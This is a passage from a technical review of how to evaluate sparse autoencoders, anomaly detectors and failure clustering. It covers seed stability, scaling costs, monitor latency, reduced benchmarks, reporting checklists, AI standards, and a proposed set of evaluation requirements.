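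The proof assumes no restrictions on the model or the data, but SAEs impose sparsity. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and rarely active together, u and v need two active coordinates where z₁ and z₂ need one, so sparsity favors the original factors. Song and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this precise. Under certain conditions, two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents per input must be the same, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and even the best ones in the table above leave about 10% of the variance unexplained. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some agreement between seeds, but it does not guarantee it.

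### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

Archetypal SAEs (Fel et al., 2025) build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points. The published results showed much better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that those runs had all started from the same dictionary, so the distance between them was zero before training began. When each run had a random start, the archetypal SAEs ended about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK SAEs (0.35 against 0.17, measured as average cosine distance to the nearest direction).

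Brzozowski and Chung also found a fault in the similarity measure. If all activations share a large average component, directions built from them point partly the same way regardless of what they represent. Subtracting the average activation reduced the average similarity of a language model's starting directions from 0.36 to 0.002.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the percentage of live latents that counted as shared under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also shut down about 90% of the latents. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

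With the penalty, steering success rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, counting only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check. Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Under a looser rule that uses only decoder directions, fewer than 10% of their unpenalised latents had a match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents matched in all three seeds on the same layer of the same model, with a dictionary half the size.

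Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAE training runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Its one-latent probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673, which is within the noise that Chanin measured on other SAEs. Pooling requires several training runs, and it may discard a rare latent that matters for safety.

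### Resampling clusters

For failure clusters, a new seed may change nothing. Hierarchical clustering has no random step, so it gives the same tree whenever it runs on the same images. The VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP does have one, because UMAP uses random numbers when it arranges the images. In both cases, an evaluator also needs to know whether the clusters would survive a slightly different set of failures:

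1. Draw a random 80% of the failures without replacement. Drawing with replacement would create duplicates, which a density-based algorithm could mistake for a dense group.
2. Run the whole method again, including the rule that chooses the number of clusters.
3. Repeat this about 50 times, and compare pairs of results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI) on the images that both samples contain.

Stable clusters can still be wrong. In the earlier example, eight gaze failures lay on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25, and each close pair (0 and 1, 4 and 5, and so on) had its own cause. With two clusters, k-means finds the same split in any sample of six failures, so the ARI is always 1, although each cluster mixes two causes. With three clusters, it can split either the left half or the right half equally well, and these two results have an ARI of 0.30. With four, it finds the true causes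 unless the sample leaves out both failures from one cause. Choosing the most stable number of clusters would therefore correctly rule out three, but would select two over the correct four by a small margin.

The ARI for the whole grouping can also stay high when a small cluster is lost. To check for this, the evaluator can match each original cluster with the most similar new one and divide the number of images they share by the number of distinct images in the two combined. If the original cluster has 20 images, the new one has 22 and they share 18, the result is 18/24, or 0.75. If the cluster for a rare cause often scores near zero, an engineer needs more data before relying on it.

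### A procedure for repeated training

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. If a latent found in one run has a 70% chance of reappearing in any other, it will appear in both of the other runs in a three-seed study 49% of the time, so the study will label many such latents stable. The table shows how this changes with more runs. The last column gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the chance of reappearing for a latent that appears in all the other runs.

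| Other runs | Chance that a 70% latent appears in all of them | Lower limit for a latent found in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 24% | 47% |
| 9 | 4% | 72% |
| 95 | almost 0 | 97% |

A developer with only one training run can still roughly estimate which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stable latents from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely a latent's direction matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Contrary to their expectation, latents in crowded regions were more stable. They left out latents that recurred in only some runs, which makes the task easier, and a predictor fitted early in training did much worse later on. Such a predictor can help a developer decide which latents to check first, but confirming that they are stable still requires repeated runs.

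When several runs are possible, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Give every run new starting weights and a new data order. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept the order fixed, which probably makes dictionaries agree more. If the claim is about a kind of network and not one particular network, retrain the network too. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained three networks for each of six physics problems and three SAEs on each network, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of variation.
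2. Use at least five runs for an average overlap and ten for claims about individual latents.
3. Subtract the average activation before training, then match encoder and decoder directions one to one. Report PW-MCC and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for all latents and for live ones, and break the results down by how often latents fire. Include a randomly rotated dictionary as the chance level.
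4. If anyone will edit the model through a latent, check that its counterpart has the same effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting the number of matched pairs that pass such a test next to the number with a high similarity.
5. Base the confidence interval on runs, not latents. With 33,000 latents, an overlap of 42% would have an interval of only about half a percentage point either way, but this would describe a single pair of SAEs. Five runs give ten pairs, which are not independent because each run belongs to four of them. Leave out one run at a time and average the remaining six pairs. If the five averages are 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44, the jackknife standard error is √(4/5 × 0.001), or 0.028, and the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.50.
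6. Compare subspaces if few single latents recur and the intended use involves a whole group of latents, such as removing a topic from a model. Take r perpendicular directions that span the group in each run, add up the squared cosine similarities between the two sets, and divide by r. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and about r/d for random ones in d dimensions, so a group that fills 60% of the space would score 0.6 by chance. If an investigator cites one named latent as evidence, that latent has to recur by itself.

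## Testing at larger scale

Most experiments so far have used small language models, dictionaries of up to about 130,000 latents and a few thousand failing images, but developers want to apply the same methods to much larger systems. A claim that a method "scales" may mean that it can handle more inputs, activations with more dimensions, a larger network under study, or a larger dictionary (in clustering, more clusters). A method can scale well in one of these ways and badly in another, so an evaluator should increase one quantity at a time and measure the quality of the results and the computing resources used at each step. The evaluator should also check whether the ranking of competing methods changes, because researchers usually choose a method based on small tests and then use it on a large system.

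### More inputs

Hierarchical clustering compares every failure with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 distances for N failures. For 100,000 failures, that is about 5 billion distances, which fill 20 GB of memory at four bytes each. A million failures would need 2 TB. K-means compares each failure only with the cluster centres. With 20 clusters and 50 rounds, it computes 100 million distances for the same 100,000 failures and doesn't have to store them.

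An engineer could also cluster a random 10,000 failures, which needs only 200 MB, and assign the rest to the nearest cluster. But a cause behind 100 of the 100,000 failures would have only about ten images in the sample, and a density-based algorithm may label them as noise. Anyone testing this shortcut should therefore plant some rare causes in the full set and report how many the clusters still cover.

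More inputs can also mean more systems to monitor. Si, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *TimeSeriesBench* that a company with tens of thousands of time series cannot maintain a separate anomaly detector for each. They compared detectors trained on one series at a time with detectors trained on all the series in a data set. On measurements from network equipment, the F1 of Donut, a type of autoencoder, fell from 0.989 to 0.580 when one model covered every series. The F1 of FITS, a general time-series model, rose from 0.898 to 0.963. A company choosing between the two based on single-series tests would have picked Donut, which was the worse shared detector.

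### Higher-dimensional activations

A detector that measures distance can miss an anomaly when activations have many dimensions. Suppose each coordinate of a normal activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly shifts one coordinate by 5. The shift adds 25 to the squared distance from the average activation. Among normal activations, this squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2d) in d dimensions, so the increase is 5.6 standard deviations in 10 dimensions but only 0.28 in 4,096. Real activations are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller, but a detector that works on low-dimensional activations still needs to be tested on high-dimensional ones.

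The size of an SAE also grows with the dimension of the activations, because its encoder and decoder each have one weight per latent for each dimension. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 1.1 billion weights. An SAE with 16.8 million latents would have 137 billion, about 17 times as many as the language model.

Some newer designs cover several layers at once. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a public collection of SAEs and related models for Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In their multi-layer models, a latent can help reconstruct several layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. To save training time, they initialize these models from trained single-layer SAEs.

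### The cost of a wider dictionary

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. The largest had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. For an SAE with n latents, of which k are active, they fitted this formula to the share of the variation in GPT-4's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

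error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. The second term does not depend on n and equals 0.20, so a wider dictionary alone could never reduce the error below that.

Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations may contribute to this floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate them. Across 150 synthetic surfaces, a surface's number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell with width, and its curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width.

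Wider SAEs also need more training. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Together, these results imply that total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, so sixteen times as many latents would need about 97 times the compute.

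Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train an SAE with some 70,000 latents. If the same rule held in their case, an SAE with just over a million latents would take about 1,160 hours. Training that SAE and three baselines with five seeds each would take more than 23,000 hours on one graphics processor. Few groups have that much computing time, so a realistic plan is to run all the baselines and seeds at several smaller widths, check whether the gaps between methods grow or shrink as width increases, and train only one or two SAEs at full size.

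Storage can be easier to reduce. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE can train repeatedly on a smaller set of stored activations. Their main experiment used BatchTopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column of the table gives the smallest tested number of distinct activations that brought explained variance within 0.005 of the best value at the larger budget.

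| Latents | Best explained variance, 128 million tokens | Best explained variance, 1.28 billion tokens | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 | 0.653 | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 0.661 | 0.681 | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.703 | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 0.673 | 0.720 | 160 million |

At two bytes per number, 1.28 billion of these activations take up 10.5 TB, while 160 million take up 1.3 TB. But how many activations are needed depends on the text. With 32,000 latents and a budget of 640 million tokens, 40 million activations were enough for Python code, but mathematical text needed 80 million.

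A smaller store may also leave out rare concepts. If a concept occurs in a fraction p of tokens, and the U stored activations are independent, the chance that the store has no example of it is (1 − p)^U. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this is about 20% with 160 million activations and almost zero with 1.28 billion. Repeating the stored activations cannot supply a missing concept, and explained variance would hardly change without it. Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, absorption, interpretation and probing, none of which tests whether the smaller store yields the same latents. A safety team looking for rare behaviour should check whether it does before deleting the rest of its data.

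### Which measures improve with width

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally did better on four measures besides reconstruction error:

- the language model's loss when the reconstruction replaces its activations
- how well the best single latent predicts a labelled property, over 61 tasks
- how well simple word patterns explain when latents fire
- how few output words change when someone switches off a latent.

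The second result may partly reflect the larger number of latents to choose from, so it needs a comparison with a frozen encoder of the same width.

How much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) appears to degrade a model's predictions depends heavily on the measure used. With a 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4 had a loss-recovered score of 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues found that it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

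They also warn that comparing reconstruction error between widths is unfair, because a wider SAE can pass on more information with the same number of active latents. There are about 2^426 ways to choose 32 active latents from 131,072, and about 2^650 ways to choose 32 from 16.8 million. The choice of latents can therefore carry about 650 bits instead of 426, before counting how strongly each one fires.

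Automated interpretation scores are also hard to compare. McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs for Gemma 3 1B reconstructed activations better, but that width had no significant effect on interpretability. However, latents in wide dictionaries tend to be more specific, and a test may not detect that a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier automated test gave the description "stop" a high score, although that description also covers many phrases that don't activate the latent. Random texts rarely contain such phrases, so an evaluator comparing widths should add them.

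Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider. Karvonen and colleagues found this in every design they tested, and *HiPACE* (2026) attributes the same finding to the 2024 work that first described absorption. More training data does not necessarily help. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption rose with the number of distinct training activations in SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents, even as reconstruction improved.

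Wide dictionaries can also contain many dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, but they kept the dead share of their own largest SAE to 7% by changing the training. *Med-SegLens* (2026) applies SAEs to a network for medical images. Its largest dictionaries split features and had many more dead latents, and a medium size worked best.

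| Measure | Usual effect of a wider dictionary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better | Gao, Koriagin, McDougall and their colleagues |
| Best single latent for a known property | Better | Gao and colleagues |
| Automated interpretation | Better or unchanged | Karvonen, McDougall and their colleagues |
| Absorption | Worse | Karvonen and colleagues, *HiPACE* |
| Removing a spurious correlation (SCR) | Worse in most designs | Karvonen and colleagues |
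| Share of latents that recur with a new seed | Worse | Paulo and Belrose |
| Share of dead latents | Worse unless training prevents it | Gao and colleagues, *Med-SegLens* |

An SAE can gain live latents without finding more concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks trained on tasks that limit the number of meaningful features. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a weak penalty the count kept rising because the SAE split the same features into smaller pieces.

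*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a related risk. Some concepts may occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, might form a circle. A sparse autoencoder can keep reducing its error by placing more latents around that circle, and so learn far fewer concepts than it has latents. Whether this happens in real language models is still uncertain.

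### Scoring a sample of latents

A random sample of latents is enough to estimate a dictionary's average interpretation score. If an evaluator scores 200 random latents out of 73,728, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average is 0.15/√200, or about 0.011. The difference between the averages of two SAEs scored this way has a standard error of about 0.015, so a gap below about 0.03 could easily be due to sampling. With 1,000 latents per SAE, that threshold falls to about 0.013.

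A dictionary ten times as wide needs no larger sample for the same precision, but the sample can easily miss rare latents. If one latent in 1,000 relates to deception, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing any. An evaluator who cares about such latents has to search for them separately.

Wider dictionaries need more text because each latent fires less often. McDougall and colleagues used about 2.1 million tokens for their reconstruction tests. With 50 active latents per token, the average latent in a dictionary of 16,384 latents would fire about 6,400 times on that text, compared with only 100 times in a dictionary of about a million. Many latents would fire far less often than average, too rarely to support a reliable description.

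### Larger networks under study

A dictionary of the same size usually captures less of a larger language model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and that their error fell more slowly as the number of latents increased. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,000 latents on three Qwen3 models. The best explained variance was 0.796 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.743 for the one with 8 billion.

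Results from one layer may not apply to another. Zaher and colleagues found that the benefit of extra width varied between layers, and that activation geometry predicted this benefit better than layer depth did. A scaling test should therefore cover early, middle and late layers in networks of at least two sizes before anyone extrapolates to a third.

### Run time and delay

A monitor has to keep up with the system it monitors. If a camera records 30 frames per second and a detector takes 50 milliseconds per frame, the detector can process only 20 frames per second. After one minute it has 600 unprocessed frames, which would take another 30 seconds to process. SelfOracle predicted crashes at most six seconds ahead, so a 30-second delay would make its warnings useless. The detector would have to skip frames or run on faster hardware.

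Si and colleagues timed learned time-series detectors on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and all of them took far less than 50 milliseconds per sample. The slowest, FCVAE, repeats a sampling procedure for every input. A simple autoregressive model, which predicts each measurement from earlier ones, offered the best balance of accuracy and speed. The researchers left out statistical methods that compare new data with the whole history, because these slow down as the history grows and may become too slow after months of use even if they are fast enough in a short test.

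These detectors are small, so their speed is a poor guide to monitoring a large language model. The computation an SAE monitor needs can be estimated from its size. For each token, the encoder multiplies every activation value by one weight per latent. With 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, this takes about 0.54 billion multiplications, or about 7% of the roughly 8 billion that Llama 3.1 8B needs to process the token. Monitoring all 32 layers would roughly triple the total computation. Actual measurements should also include peak memory and the response times of the slowest 1% of responses, since the delays that matter most may not show up in an average.

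A detector that computes quickly can still raise an alarm late if it needs data from much of the anomaly first. So Si and colleagues also scored detectors by counting an anomaly as found only if the alarm came within a fixed number of measurements. On the WSD data set, with one model for all series, the autoregressive model had an F1 of 0.928 without the limit and a plain autoencoder had 0.919. With a limit of ten measurements, the autoencoder scored higher, at 0.752 to 0.725.

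### When a small benchmark can replace a large one

A reduced benchmark is useful for comparing methods if it ranks them in nearly the same order as the full one. To test this, an evaluator runs a shared set of methods on both and calculates Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Five methods form ten pairs. If the two benchmarks disagree about the order of one pair, τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Five methods are too few for a convincing test, because two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. With ten methods, τ for unrelated rankings has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.25.

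Similar scores do not guarantee similar rankings. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes that use a language model's activations to predict whether its answers are reliable. A score of 1 means that a probe ranks the answers perfectly by reliability, and 0 means that it ranks them no better than chance. The full study took more than 10,000 GPU hours, so the researchers also offer a smaller version with three test sets instead of six and three kinds of test instead of five. These probes are supervised, but reducing a benchmark poses the same problem for unsupervised methods.

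The average absolute difference between the full and reduced scores was at most 0.093, and Stacey and colleagues conclude that the reduced version is a reliable approximation. But this largest difference occurred for long answers when the probes had trained on other data sets, where all eleven supervised methods for Llama scored between −0.05 and 0.05 on the full benchmark. An average error of 0.093 is nearly as large as that range, so the reduced version cannot reliably rank these methods. For short answers after training on a different task, the average difference was 0.049 and the Llama scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.35, so the reduced version can probably separate the best methods from the worst, but not methods with similar scores.

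The two versions also share test sets, which makes them agree more. For short answers, the reduced version keeps two of the three sets. If it reuses the same results, its average differs from the full average by only a third of the gap between the average score on the two kept sets and the score on the omitted one. A difference of 0.049 would then mean a gap of about 0.15, and that gap is a better guide to how the methods might do on new data.

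Evidence for SAEs is mixed. CE-Bench agreed fairly well with SAEBench's automated interpretation scores, but Gulko and colleagues had tuned it on the same SAEs. Training an SAE on the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso takes only 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Matryoshka SAEs do well both on that data and in SAEBench, but agreement about one design does not show that the full rankings match.

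Shorter training can produce the same ranking as longer training but show a much smaller difference. In Koriagin and colleagues' results, the four dictionary widths ranked in the same order at 128 million and 1.28 billion tokens, but the advantage of 64,000 latents over 32,000 was only 0.004 at 128 million tokens, compared with 0.022 at 1.28 billion. A researcher who ran only the shorter test might have decided that the wider dictionary was not worth the extra compute.

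An evaluator designing a reduced benchmark should choose its tasks using one group of methods and calculate τ on another. Running the full benchmark twice with different seeds shows how much agreement is possible. If the reduced version comes close to that level, researchers can use it to discard weak methods, then run the full benchmark on the few that remain.

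## Reporting results and drafting a shared standard

To rerun an experiment, a reader needs the exact versions of the code, data and software packages, the list of files in each split, the seeds and the type of hardware. None of this shows whether the result deserves belief. If the code keeps whichever of 100 checkpoints has the highest test score, anyone who runs it will get the same inflated score. To judge the result, the reader also needs to know:

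- how many settings the team tried for each method, including the baselines
- which rule and which data decided between settings and checkpoints
- the score of every training run, with an interval for the average
- what a null baseline and a simple baseline scored on the same test
- how much time and memory each method used
- which runs crashed, which data sets the team left out and where the method lost.

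A team with a new detector could report most of this in a few lines: "AUROC 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93 over five training runs) on 9,800 normal images and 200 anomalies. We tried 12 settings and chose one by its error on normal validation images. A plain autoencoder with the same budget and selection rule scored 0.90." A reader can see that the 0.01 lead over the autoencoder may be noise.

### Whether checklists change what researchers report

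NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for its 2019 submissions. When the organisers asked reviewers whether the answers had helped them evaluate a paper, 34% said yes, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) report in *REFORMS* that about half of submitted papers included the necessary code and data the year before the checklist, and over 75% did once it was in place.

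The checklist may not have caused that rise. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven kinds of information, such as open code, data splits and hardware. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the increase began before any of the conferences introduced a checklist. They also compared how quickly reporting of each kind of information grew before and after each conference introduced its checklist (at one conference, an optional statement). Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of 35 cases, no more than chance would produce. The exception was hardware descriptions, whose growth at NeurIPS rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

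This comparison could miss a real effect. If a checklist raised reporting immediately and the increase stayed the same size in later years, the trend line would be higher but no steeper. The later trend for one conference is also based on only two years, and the use of open data was already at 91% in 2024, so it has little room to grow.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that reporting was higher on 8 of 10 checklist items than in 50 papers from 2018, then hardly changed over the following year. But the later figures are authors' own answers, while researchers checked the 50 older papers by hand, so some of the rise may come from authors rating themselves generously. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an author who invented the results could tick every box.

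Someone else has to rerun the code to confirm that it gives the published numbers, and reruns are slow. Kapoor and colleagues describe a special issue of a sociology journal whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Promises to share material later are often not kept. Of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered data on request, 1,669 yielded no data.

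Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of the experimental papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They did not rerun any of them. An earlier study had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data (86%), and 5 of 15 with open data only (33%). In 2024 these two groups made up 64% and 27% of papers, which gives

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The two rates are based on so few papers that their 95% intervals run from 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%. The growth in sharing is well established, but the level of reproducibility remains uncertain.

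### What the checklists miss

None of the seven items that Coakley and colleagues counted would reveal that a team chose its checkpoints with the test labels. Open code still helps, since Lu and Yan found the oracle rule in UB-GOLD by reading its public code. But papers should state the rule that produced a score so that readers don't have to search a repository for it.

REFORMS, a checklist of 32 items in eight groups agreed by 19 researchers from several disciplines, comes closer. Its items cover how the team selected and tuned its models, why the baselines are appropriate, how it prevented leaks from the test data and how uncertain the results are, all of which apply to unsupervised methods. However, Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for studies that use machine learning to answer a scientific question. They exclude papers that aim to develop a better method, but note that parts of the checklist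 could be useful there too.

The checklist also calls for the outcome variable (the quantity a model predicts) and how often each outcome occurs. A team can report the definition of an anomaly and the contamination rate for a detector, or the planted causes for failure clusters. An SAE has no outcome variable, so the team would have to name the labelled concepts in its probing tasks, which are only a proxy for what the SAE should find. No item covers whether a second training run produces the same latents or clusters.

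Developers also publish datasheets, which describe how a data set was made, and model cards, which briefly describe a model's intended use, training and test results. A datasheet is the natural place to record that a benchmark's creators removed 1,203 overlapping images, or who decided when each anomaly in a time series begins. A model card for an SAE could list the language model and layer, the L0, the share of latents that were dead and the share that recurred in other runs.

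### Formal standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. Their joint committee had published 44 documents by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the government of Luxembourg. None of the major documents it lists has anomaly detection or sparse autoencoders in its title.

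The closest match, the draft ISO/IEC 4213, sets out ways to measure the performance of models for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. It will replace a 2022 specification on classification. A detector with a fixed threshold sorts inputs into two classes, so the classification part should apply to it. The clustering part is relevant to failure clusters, but an evaluator would still need to check how a recommended measure treats rare causes, because an average over all images can hide them.

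Two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 cover the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well a network maintains its performance when conditions change. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a property such as a stable output. Part 3, a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods. It requires developers to describe the conditions a network will meet, set and justify thresholds, and test disturbances both separately and in combination. After release, developers must regularly repeat the test on data from actual use.

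The draft of part 3 also covers conditions outside the intended domain, such as Austrian speakers using a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. A robust recogniser keeps working on Austrian speech, whereas an anomaly detector has to flag it as outside the domain. A developer could apply the draft to a detector that is itself a neural network, but passing would show only that its performance is steady, not that it is good.

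The explainability specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes methods that can help developers, users and others understand a model's behaviour, but it does not set a score for an SAE to reach. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A carmaker would use it to argue that a whole function is safe, and a detector or an analysis of failure clusters would be one part of that argument.

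The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The first, EN 18286, requires developers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system with rules for documentation and life-cycle control (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It covers how an organisation is managed, so a company could comply and still tune a detector on its test labels. Drafts on risk management and logging went out for comment in May 2026, and others on data sets and computer vision are in preparation.

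A European standard gains legal weight once the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, lists 14 October 2026 as the date this presumption begins to apply to EN 18286.

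In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capabilities. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, uses statistical models that split the variation in scores into its sources. Such models could also separate the effects of seeds, data sets and methods in a detector comparison. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, has also issued best practices for evaluations, but they don't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, the two steps that cause most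 of the problems for unsupervised methods.

| Document | Latest known status | Use for detectors, clusters and SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Draft registered in May 2026, under review | Clustering in general; detectors as classifiers; SAEs outside its scope |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published August 2023 | Robustness of a neural detector |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft of December 2025, enquiry vote closed | Robustness of a neural detector |
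| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published September 2025 | General guidance on explanations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Part of a vehicle's safety argument |
| EN 18286 | Published 2026 | Only through the developer's procedures |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026, comments closed in March | Reporting practices for benchmarks; no specific tests |

### A proposed set of requirements

The requirements below are a proposal that no standards body has adopted. They combine existing practices, such as setting thresholds in advance, with conditions that would have exposed faults in published evaluations. The core requirements apply to detectors, failure clusters and SAEs.

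| Core requirement | Pass condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Before the final test, a dated plan names the intended use, one main metric and the smallest difference that would matter | Chanin found that metrics hardly agree on similar SAEs |
| Data | The team identifies all versions, splits and exclusions and the source of the labels; no test item appears in training or tuning data | Corrected training data reversed a finding in OpenOOD |
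| Selection | A user without the test labels could apply the same rule; any other score carries the label "upper bound" | Oracle selection added about five points in Lu and Yan's tests |
| Budget | Every method gets the same number of settings and attempts, and the team reports them all | In Lyu's tests, the best of many random attempts rivalled real detectors |
| Metrics | Each score appears with its chance level, and the metrics fit the intended use | Flagging everything gave an F1 of 0.87 on one split |
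| Baselines | The method beats a null baseline of the same size, and a lead over a rival remains after subtracting each method's null score; a claim of practical value also requires beating a simple baseline | Frozen encoders kept about 62% of an SAE's probing advantage over guessing |
| Repeats | At least five training runs per method with new seeds, or resampled data if the method has no random step; the 95% interval for the lead is above zero | The seed explained 71% of the variation in one probing comparison |
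| Failures | The team lists crashed runs, excluded cases and tests the method lost | Some of Johnston's models never learned the behaviour to detect |
| Rerun | Someone outside the team runs one script and gets the main score within a tolerance set in advance | Journal editors reproduced 7 of 12 papers |

The metrics row needs a separate entry for each kind of method. The entry for detectors would include the number of anomalies, plus recall and the false positive rate at a threshold set on normal data. The entry for failure clusters would include purity, coverage and the number of clusters. The entry for SAEs would include reconstruction, L0 and a test of the intended use, such as RAVEL for editing.

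Two further parts apply only to some teams. The scalability part is for those that recommend a method for larger systems than a single test covers, and the interpretability part is for those that ask others to rely on the meaning of a latent, a cluster or an alarm.

| Part | Requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Sizes | Every method runs at two or more sizes at least a factor of four apart, with only one quantity changed |
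| Scalability | Quality | The main metric stays above the plan's minimum at every size |
| Scalability | Cost | Training time, peak memory and the slowest 1% of response times stay within the plan's limits |
| Scalability | Ranking | No two methods with a clear difference at one size swap places at another; otherwise the claim covers only the tested sizes |
| Interpretability | Null baseline | Descriptions predict new cases better than descriptions produced in the same way from a null baseline |
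| Interpretability | Human or causal check | People who don't know which method they are judging predict new cases from the description, or changing the named cause changes the network's behaviour as described |
| Interpretability | Repeat runs | Every named latent or cluster recurs in nine further runs |

The numbers in these conditions are judgments. Someone monitoring a model for a rare danger might want more than nine further runs, while someone exploring a data set could accept fewer.

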